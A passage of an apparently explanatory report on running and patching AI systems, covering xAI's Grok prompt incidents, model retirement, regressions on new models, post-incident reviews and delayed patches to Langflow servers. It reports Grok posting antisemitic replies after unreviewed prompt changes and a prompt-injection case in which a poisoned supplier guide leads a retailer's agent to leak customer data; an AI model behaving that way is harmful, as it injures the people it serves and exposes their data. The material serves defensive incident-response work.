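Early on 14 May, somebody altered Grok's system prompt without authorisation, and the chatbot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the change had bypassed its prompt review process. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. According to VentureBeat, xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

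The next failure had a different cause. xAI (2025) explains that an update to other code, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, unintentionally added outdated instructions to Grok's input to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. the next day, about 16 hours after the update.

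xAI says it normally tests a new model alone and then together with Grok's system prompt and tools. It doesn't say whether it ran those tests on the July update, which changed neither the model nor, on xAI's account, the prompt that staff meant to use. To find the cause, engineers tested individual instructions, much as Reid did with his help page. They then deleted the outdated set and replayed the posts that had triggered the bad replies.

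xAI made another change at about the same time. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* found that on 6 July xAI had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. xAI removed the line on the night of 8 July, but its statement doesn't list the line as a cause. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that a later version of the prompt again contained the line, with a stricter demand for evidence. Because the two changes were so close together, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

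A review of the prompt file that nobody could bypass would have been enough in May, but in July someone also had to check what the model received. The retailer can do this by hashing all the fixed instructions just before sending each request to the provider. If the hash doesn't match the approved release, the software should alert the SOC and use the last approved version. An employee could defeat the check by also changing the approved hash, so that change should require two people.

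### Pinned models and forced retirement

Pinning a model version works only until the provider retires that version, after which every request for it fails.

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) compares the notice that providers give before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Google publishes the earliest possible shutdown date for its generally available Gemini models and gives at least two weeks for previews.

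Kim then searched GitHub for changes that moved software away from retired models, and matched 3,933 of them to models that had already shut down. After correcting for irrelevant matches, he estimated that 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date. The median was 39 days late. Longer notice seemed to help. Of the moves from Anthropic's models, 89% came too late, compared with 13% for a service that OpenAI had retired with a year's notice. Leaving that service also required more rewriting, which may have encouraged people to plan.

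Two people who read a sample of the late changes judged that 40% repaired a live system, while 45% looked planned and did not mention a fault. The sample comes from public code, including projects that few people use, so a company with a support contract may be more punctual. However, popular projects were no more punctual than unpopular ones.

In 94% of cases, developers had written the model's name directly into the program, so replacing it required a code edit. About 8% of the genuine moves involved a silent failure. One program for identifying dog breeds hid the error and labelled every dog a golden retriever. Among all the matched changes, only 4.5% of descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression suite.

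The retailer should record the model's retirement date in its inventory and keep the model's name in a settings file. Kim suggests an automatic check that stops developers from releasing software that uses a model close to retirement. The retailer should also set up an alert for whenever the provider rejects the model's name. Without one, an agent that responds to this error with an apology could keep doing so for weeks.

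Retiring a model also rules out rolling back to any release that depends on it. If release 57 uses a retired model, Reid can't return to that release, even if he has stored its prompt. He needs to test another fallback before the model's shutdown date.

### Old prompts on new models

A newer model is usually better on average, but it may be worse at something the retailer needs. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested this on three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model the same 900 questions and tasks 50 times, and counted an item as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

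From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three tests, but the newer model did reliably worse on between 5.0% and 8.3% of the items in each test. The move to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the score for following instructions by 3.9 points under strict marking, but the loss almost disappeared when the marking ignored small differences in format. A person might not care about those differences, but software that expects an order number in a particular place could stop working.

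Changes to a prompt or model are especially likely to break requirements that the prompt doesn't state. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, checked 60 requirements across three tasks, such as writing product descriptions, while they changed the prompt and the model. Performance fell in 22.9% of comparisons between model versions. Large falls were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left out as for those it stated. One update made GPT-4o 14% less likely to mention customer support information.

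Yang and colleagues found that models followed each instruction less well as the number of instructions in the prompt grew, with performance falling by up to 19%. Reid should therefore add only the requirements that the model misses to the prompt, and keep tests for the others. For example, if the agent always gives the support phone number without being told to, a regression test will show when it stops.

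The model that marks the tests can change too. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) compared successive models' grades with human assessors' grades for how well a passage answered a search query. On one set of queries, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini reduced exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt and raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. If the retailer uses a model to mark its agent's answers, it should pin that model as well and never replace it at the same time as the agent's model. Otherwise Reid won't know whether a change in the scores came from the answers or the marking.

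Old prompts don't always need much work to run on a new model. When Casey and colleagues replaced Claude 3 Haiku, which was close to retirement, the existing prompt worked surprisingly well on several other models, and adapting it for one of them didn't clearly improve results overall. Two models failed because they couldn't produce the required format consistently. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first move to a new model, but a couple of weeks once it had a structured process with regression tests. The studies of falling scores and Verint's experience are compatible, since a prompt can work well overall and still fail on a few important tasks. A retailer that already has good tests can find out in days whether its old prompt still works.

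### The review after the incident

Once the agent is stable, the people who responded should meet to work out how the incident happened and what to change. Urgent repairs shouldn't wait for this meeting. CoSAI recommends a blameless review that produces a timeline, identifies root causes and lists actions, each with an owner and a deadline. It also recommends tracking the actions until they are complete.

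The timeline should come from records rather than memory and start before the alert. For the Alder leak, it begins when the retailer issued a token that gave access to every customer's record. It continues with the intruder's login to the supplier's account, the edit to the guide and the nightly job that indexed it. A timeline that began at 14:02 on the day of the leak would make the model look like the only cause.

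In a review without blame, the reviewers still record what people did, but they also ask why it made sense at the time. The analyst took 17 minutes to confirm the leak. If the reviewers blame her for being slow, the next analyst may switch the agent off without investigating, or keep quiet about a delay. If they instead ask what she was doing, they may find that she had to open three systems to compare two customer numbers, which Reid can fix.

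The actions might look like this:

| What the review found | Action | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software indexed suppliers' guides without a check | Hold every changed guide until someone approves it | Helen Marsh | 11 December |
| The analyst had to search for the two customer numbers | Show both in the alert | SOC manager | 18 December |
| The agent's token also served the nightly sales report | Give the report its own token | Tom Reid | 18 December |
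| No test covered instructions hidden in documents | Add the Alder attack and its variants to the regression tests | Tom Reid | 11 December |

The SOC manager can ask for proof that each action in the table is finished, such as a changed guide that the system refused to index. "Improve awareness of prompt injection" would be a poor action because nobody could tell when it was finished.

The last action is to turn the incident into a permanent test. Reid stores the poisoned guide, the customer's question and the condition for passing. The test passes if neither the database's response nor the agent's reply contains another customer's data. It must fail on release 57 and pass on release 58. From then on, it runs before every release, including those that change only the model.

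Such tests accumulate. After 50 incidents with 300 runs each, Reid has 15,000 runs, which take about 21 hours one after another or one hour if he runs 20 at a time. The tests also need maintenance. If the retailer extends its return period to 60 days for Christmas, the test for the 90-day promise will start rejecting correct answers. Whoever changes the policy should have to update the test the same day, or engineers will get used to ignoring it.

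## Why fixes are delayed inside organisations

Reid can test a small software update in a day, but the retailer may take three weeks to install it, and for most of that time nobody is working on the update.

### Where 21 days go

Suppose the retailer's marketing team writes product descriptions with a tool built on Langflow, an open-source program for assembling AI agents by connecting boxes on a screen. The team runs the tool on its own server. Langflow's developers publish a security advisory and a patch on 1 October, and the retailer finishes installing the patch on 22 October. The example is invented, but none of its stages is unusual.

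| Stage | Days | Days of hands-on work | What fills the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the advisory | 2 | 0 | Nobody reads the shared mailbox |
| Find the owner | 3 | 0 | The SOC asks IT, IT asks the data team, and the data team asks marketing |
| Test the patch | 7 | 1 | Reid waits for a test server, then for marketing to tell him what a good description looks like |
| Wait for the change board | 7 | 0 | The managers who approve changes to live systems meet once a week, and met yesterday |
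| Roll out the patch | 2 | 2 | Nothing |

Only three of the 21 days are hands-on work. If new software made the tests and the roll-out ten times as fast, the retailer would save 2.7 days. A program that compares new advisories with the inventory could also save the first two days. Even if all these tools worked instantly, the retailer would still spend 16 days waiting for people.

Changing the rules could save more time than the tools. If the board agreed to approve patches on condition that they pass their tests, Reid could apply for approval on the day he starts testing. The two seven-day stages would then overlap, and the whole process would take 14 days.

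Faster tools elsewhere can make the wait for the board longer. If the board can examine 20 changes a week and 25 arrive, after 12 weeks it will have a backlog of 60 changes, or three weeks' work. AI has made it quicker to find flaws and write patches, so more changes are arriving. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that large suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

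### Research on patch delays

The most detailed evidence on these waits comes from hospitals' servers, not AI systems. Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022), in *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, studied an Australian state's health agency and the American company it paid to patch 1,500 servers. They analysed the spreadsheets the teams used to track tasks from October 2016 to May 2021, and sat in on 66 meetings. They excluded 43 of the 232 finished tasks for reasons such as duplicate entries and missing dates. Of the remaining 189, 132 (about 70%) were late by the agency's own time limits.

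Most late tasks had more than one cause. The researchers counted 417 causes in all, about three per task. The last column below is a judgement about AI systems, which the study didn't cover.

| Cause | Share | Does it plausibly carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coordination among teams, customers and vendors | 24.9% | Yes, and it may be worse, because more parties supply the parts |
| Late inputs, such as a scan report or a vendor's patch | 16.8% | Yes, especially for hosted models |
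| Complex or faulty patches | 13.7% | Yes, since prompts, documents and models affect one another |
| Work that only people can do | 13.4% | Yes, because somebody has to judge the answers |
| Too few staff, machines or hours | 9.6% | Probably, where only one or two people understand the system |
| Approval rules, holidays and change freezes | 7.4% | It depends on the organisation |
| No permission to interrupt the service | 6.0% | Less, because a new prompt needs no restart |
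| Limits of the patching tools | 4.6% | Yes, since ordinary scanners don't examine prompts |
| Poor planning and execution | The rest | Yes |

These are shares of the causes of delay, not of the time lost, so perfect coordination would not necessarily save a quarter of the time. A single missing approval can delay a patch by months. In one case, the teams allowed a week to upgrade an old web browser, but the task took 11 months. A price quote was awaiting approval in September, and in October somebody still had to confirm that it had come through. In another case, an engineer asked to move a server's patching slot because it clashed with the nightly backup, and five weeks later the business had not answered.

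In the two organisations, delays between internal teams were more common than delays caused by outsiders. People missed emails or didn't know whom to contact when a patch failed.

More than half of the late tasks (54%) were in the deployment stage, where a restart could interrupt a hospital's work and needed the hospital's consent. The longest delays, averaging 3.6 months, were in testing and in deciding which flaws mattered. For an AI system, testing will probably account for more of the delay. A new prompt can go live in minutes, but Reid may need hundreds of runs to test it and a colleague to decide what counts as a good answer.

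These shares come from two organisations in one health system, so they can't be assumed to hold elsewhere. Dissanayake and colleagues expected complex patches, manual work and restarts to cause delays in other industries too, but thought that approvals and staffing would vary. Older studies they review also found that delays are common. In one survey of 50 system administrators, 70% avoided installing patches, and another study found that only 14% of patches were installed on time.

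Newer data cover many more organisations but are less informative about causes. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* uses data from more than 16,500 penetration tests from the security company Cobalt. In these tests, an organisation pays testers to attack its systems and report the flaws. The best organisations fix half of their high-risk flaws within 10 days, while the slowest tenth take 249 days. Both groups start with about the same share of serious flaws, so the difference in speed arises after the testers report them. This is consistent with the hospital findings, although slow organisations may also have older software that is harder to repair.

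Cyentia's survey of 450 security staff and leaders found that 57% of top executives believed their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of the people who do the repairs agreed. Anyone judging whether the retailer meets its deadlines should therefore ask Reid as well as his director.

### Six factors specific to AI

*Divided ownership.* At the retailer, the SOC understands the advisory, a data scientist understands the Langflow tool, and marketing decides whether the tool may be offline for an afternoon. Installing the patch requires more than one of them, and any of them can delay it. *Langflow instances are getting exploited again*, from the news site The Stack, describes Langflow's main users as developers, data scientists and product managers. *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), from the security company CrowdSec, adds that an installation often starts as an internal prototype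 and later acquires a public internet address. Both sources report observations and don't count the days lost. The hospital study found that coordination was the most frequent cause of delay, so it's reasonable to expect more delay when more teams are involved.

*Dependence on the provider.* The evidence for this cause is better, because some cases have dates. Microsoft took about four months to repair EchoLeak, and customers could do nothing to speed it up. How often this happens is less clear. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, attributes the low repair rate for AI flaws largely to faults in the models, which customers often can't fix. This is his opinion, and it gives customers a reason to buy the tests that Cobalt sells. He sensibly advises customers to block the model's access to their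 data in the meantime. In the Alder leak, for example, the retailer couldn't repair the model, but it could restrict the database token.

Some fixes are delayed because the fault has no CVE number or severity score. Security teams sort their work by the CVE number, which identifies a flaw in the public catalogue, and the score, which runs from 0 to 10. The health agency installed patches for the most dangerous flaws within 48 hours and left the others for the next monthly round. The fault behind the 90-day promise is in one retailer's help page, so it will never have a CVE number. No scanner will list it, and no deadline for fixing it will start.

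Severity scores can also differ between sources. CrowdSec records that one Langflow flaw scores 8.7 from GitHub and 7.5 from the US national database, which used a different version of the scale. If the retailer treats everything above 8 as urgent, whether it treats this flaw as urgent depends on which score its analyst reads. All this could plausibly delay repairs, but any estimate of how much would be a guess.

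Organisations delay some fixes because people fear breaking behaviour that nobody has specified. The fear is well founded, since Yang and colleagues found that a change of model version can make performance worse. They measured that risk but not the delay the fear causes. At the retailer, the fear accounts for some of the six idle days in testing. Nobody has written down what a good product description is, so Reid can't tell whether the patch has made any descriptions worse.

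Fixes can be delayed indefinitely when the affected tool is missing from the organisation's inventory. If the security operations centre doesn't know that marketing runs Langflow, the advisory won't reach anyone who can act on it. Most figures on this reflect beliefs. The Hacker News' *How to Secure Enterprise AI* (2026), an article promoting a guide by the security company Sygnia, cites a survey in which 67% of executives believed that unapproved AI tools had already caused a breach at their organisation. Tokens can also be missing from the records. *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents* (Jones, 2026) describes a report's warning that the identities used by software are multiplying beyond what existing systems can track.

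*Incentives to keep features live.* Marsh's bosses notice when the agent is offline, but not when an attack has been avoided. In Cobalt's survey, 97% of respondents were adding AI to their software and services, while 61% of security staff wanted a "strategic pause" to improve their defences, up from 48% a year earlier. These answers show pressure, but they don't show that any repair was delayed. The nearest measurement is from the hospital study, where 6% of the causes of delay involved a service that nobody could interrupt, though hospitals have a better reason than a shop to keep services running.

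### Repair rates and exposed servers

Cobalt's test results suggest that organisations leave serious AI flaws open unusually often.

| Measure | AI applications | All applications tested |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk share of findings, 2026 edition | 32% | 12% |
| High-risk findings fixed, 2025 edition | 21% | 69% |
| High-risk findings fixed, 2026 edition | 38% | 86% at the typical organisation |

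BetaNews' *Organizations fix under half of exploitable vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that 31% of serious findings were still open, which gives the 69%. The bottom row exaggerates the gap because its 86% describes a typical organisation, while its 38% is the share of all high-risk AI findings that were fixed. A few customers with many open flaws could pull the 38% down. The 2025 row is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still wide.

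Part of the gap may arise because AI applications are newer, so their owners have probably had less time to repair them. If organisations fix half of all serious flaws within 100 days, at a steady rate, they would have fixed about 38% (1 − 0.5^0.7) after 70 days, even with AI flaws no harder to repair than others. Cobalt's customers pay for testing, so organisations that never test may do worse. The rise from 21% to 38% is encouraging, though two editions aren't enough to establish a trend.

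Internet scans give a rough count of the self-hosted AI servers that outsiders can reach. VPNCentral's *Langflow Vulnerability Exploited to Execute Malicious Code on Exposed AI Servers* reports that a search found about 7,000 Langflow installations on the public internet, with the highest concentration in North America. Some were up to date, so the number of outdated servers found was lower. Ordinary software has the same problem. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the security company VulnCheck identified more than 7,100 vulnerable installations of Ruby on Rails, a common tool for building websites.

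### Attacks on Langflow

Three flaws in Langflow show how differently the race between patches and attackers can go.

| Flaw | Public since | Version that fixed it | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March 2026 | 1.9.0, released on 14 April | Began on 18 March |
| CVE-2026-33497 | 20 March 2026 | 1.7.1 | Began on 19 August |
| CVE-2025-3248 | 7 April 2025 | 1.3.0 | Still going on in November 2026 |

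The March attacks came faster than almost any organisation can patch. The security company Sysdig set up decoy servers within hours of the advisory (*CVE-2026-33017*, 2026). The first attack arrived 20 hours after the advisory was published, although nobody had published working attack code. Five hours later an attacker was copying the server's settings, where Langflow users typically keep passwords and keys for AI providers. Sysdig puts the median time to install a patch at about 20 days, so the retailer's 21 days would be normal.

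Patching quickly wouldn't have helped in March. The release notes for version 1.8.2 and the US national vulnerability database both listed the flaw as fixed, but when Engelberg and Ouzan (2026, *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*) ran a publicly available attack against that version for the security company JFrog, it worked. The proper fix, version 1.9.0, came out four weeks after the advisory. A retailer that installed 1.8.2 immediately would have closed the ticket and stayed vulnerable. It could have protected itself by taking the server off the public internet, and Reid could have found that the fix didn't work by running the attack on a test copy.

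Even a slow organisation had plenty of time to patch CVE-2026-33497, a flaw that lets a stranger copy the key Langflow uses to sign its login tokens. CrowdSec saw no attacks until five months after the advisory and five weeks after somebody published a ready-made attack template. It then recorded attempts from 275 internet addresses in 13 days. Many of the addresses were in a single Amazon data centre region, so there may have been only a few attackers, and CrowdSec can't tell whether any attempt succeeded. If an organisation patches after a theft but keeps the old key, the thief can still log in as an administrator, so CrowdSec advises replacing the key as well.

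The oldest flaw is the most worrying. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) shows that CISA set a deadline of 26 May 2025 for dealing with it, and collects posts from November 2026 that report attackers still using it. Forkast describes a ransomware attack on a Langflow server through the same flaw. Sysdig documented the attack in July 2026, about 15 months after the patch. Probably nobody was responsible for the server or remembered that it existed, since neither testing nor a weekly meeting explains such a long delay.

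VulnCheck's *Pwning the AI Stack* counts more than 15,000 successful attacks on the company's decoys through three Langflow flaws. The count shows that attackers still target old flaws, but it doesn't measure how many organisations they broke into, because VulnCheck leaves the decoys open on purpose.

Patching once isn't enough either. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Langflow* that IBM, which now owns the company behind Langflow, announced four more flaws on 28 October. They affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and the only remedy IBM offered was updating to 1.13.0. A team that had installed the newest release in late August had to update again nine weeks later.

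### The attackers' pace in late 2026

Government agencies now expect attacks to come sooner after a flaw becomes public. When Horne spoke on 3 November, officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had observed the rise in exploitation since September. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps victims' reports took weeks to reach the agency, or the first statement concerned only newly discovered flaws.

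The November notice says that the weaknesses were all familiar, but attackers were using AI agents to exploit them faster, more cheaply and more persistently. On 1 December the agency followed it with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute. It also reports that the NCSC wants IT teams to expose less to the internet and patch within hours.

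In the US, CISA reported intrusions across government and critical infrastructure, and urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

A retailer that needs 21 days won't cut that to a few hours by working harder on each stage. But it can close public access to a server within an hour, and both agencies also recommend limiting access. Their warnings matter most for the Langflow server and the stolen database token, and little for the 90-day promise, where no attacker is trying to act before the retailer does.

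### Remedies and their costs

The table applies five common remedies to the marketing team's case.

| Remedy | Days it could save out of 21 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines by severity | Up to 16, or none if people ignore them | Other work stops, and staff may rush a fix to meet the date |
| Pre-approved emergency changes | 7 | Fewer people check the change |
| Automatic updates | Nearly all | A bad update arrives as quickly as a good one |
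| Contract terms with the provider | None here, because the patch already existed | Negotiation and perhaps a higher price |
| One named owner | 3, and perhaps some of the idle days in testing | That person can become the bottleneck |

Deadlines have the weakest record. The health agency had a deadline for every stage, and most of its tasks were still late. The study can't show how late the tasks would have been without deadlines, but setting a date doesn't remove the reasons for waiting.

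The retailer could base its deadlines on the harm grades from its triage scale, since many AI faults have no severity score. It should also set separate deadlines for containment and repair. For a grade 1 incident, staff might have one hour to stop the harm and two days to fix the cause. If the fix fails its tests on the second day, the containment stays in place, so Reid doesn't have to release a fix he doesn't trust.

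Pre-approval targets a cause that Dissanayake and colleagues documented, since decisions in their study had to pass through several teams. CISA's call for advance authorisation points the same way, though neither source measures how many days it saves. The danger is that staff use the emergency route to avoid review, and xAI's incident in May 2025 showed what one unreviewed prompt change can do. The retailer could limit the list to changes that staff can reverse within minutes:

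- closing public access to a server
- installing a security update that has passed its tests
- removing a document from the agent's index
- returning to an earlier prompt that is known to be safe

A second person should confirm each change, and the board can review it at its next meeting. Moving to a new model or giving the agent more permissions should still need approval first.

Automatic updates, like the EchoLeak repair, save the most time, but they also distribute mistakes. The malicious version of the Amazon Q extension could have reached developers in the same way. A popular compromise is to wait a day before each update. That would have been too short a wait for Amazon Q, because AWS published its warning ten days after the attacker's change, and too long for Langflow, where the March attacks began within 20 hours.

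It makes more sense to base update policy on what a bad update could break. Marketing's tool can update itself, because if it fails, someone can write product descriptions by hand for a day. The customer-service agent should get updates only after testing, and its model should stay pinned.

Contract terms help when the provider causes the delay. The retailer can ask for prompt notice of serious flaws, a temporary workaround and a date for the repair. A small customer has little power to get these terms, and compensation doesn't recover leaked addresses. A strict repair deadline could also encourage a provider to release an incomplete fix. Free software such as Langflow usually comes without such a contract, so the retailer should be ready to switch it off.

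Naming one owner is the easiest remedy and a good place to start. In the hospital study, the person running the meetings assigned each task to a named person. The researchers thought this made people more accountable, but they didn't measure how much time it saved. They also found that some tasks stalled because the owner was on leave, or because one experienced engineer had all the difficult ones, so every owner needs a deputy with the same permissions.

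Regular testing may also help. Cyentia found that organisations with a continuous testing programme were 4.5 times as likely to fix critical flaws within three days as those that tested only for compliance or when the need arose. Those with continuous programmes probably also have more money and staff, which may explain part of the difference.

### The case for waiting

Sometimes the delay is sensible. At the health agency, staff telephoned the ambulance service before patching, even when they had approval, because a restart could interrupt an emergency response. Some patches were faulty and caused new failures. The teams reduced these risks by patching servers in batches and keeping backup servers running.

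The retailer can compare the costs roughly. Suppose an untested patch has a 5% chance of breaking the customer-service agent, at a cost of $20,000, so installing it today has an expected cost of $1,000. A week of testing would remove that risk but leave the flaw open. If attackers have a 1% chance of breaking in each day and a breach costs $300,000, the expected cost of waiting is

(1 − 0.99⁷) × $300,000 ≈ $20,000.

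The retailer should install the patch today unless it can first close the route that attackers would use. If closing it cuts the daily chance of a successful attack to 0.01%, the expected loss from waiting a week is only about $210, and it is better to test the patch first. All of these numbers are guesses, but even large errors in them wouldn't change the conclusion, because closing the route reduces the risk a hundredfold.

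The argument for waiting is stronger when the fix changes how the agent answers. A rushed new prompt might stop the agent from making the 90-day promise but cause it to give thousands of other customers wrong information about refunds. If staff are answering questions about returns in the meantime, Reid has time to test the new prompt properly.

Whoever decides to wait should record the reason, the temporary protection and the date the decision expires. For marketing's Langflow server, Reid might write that he closed public access on 1 October and will install the patch by 8 October. If he misses that date, the server is shut down until he installs it.
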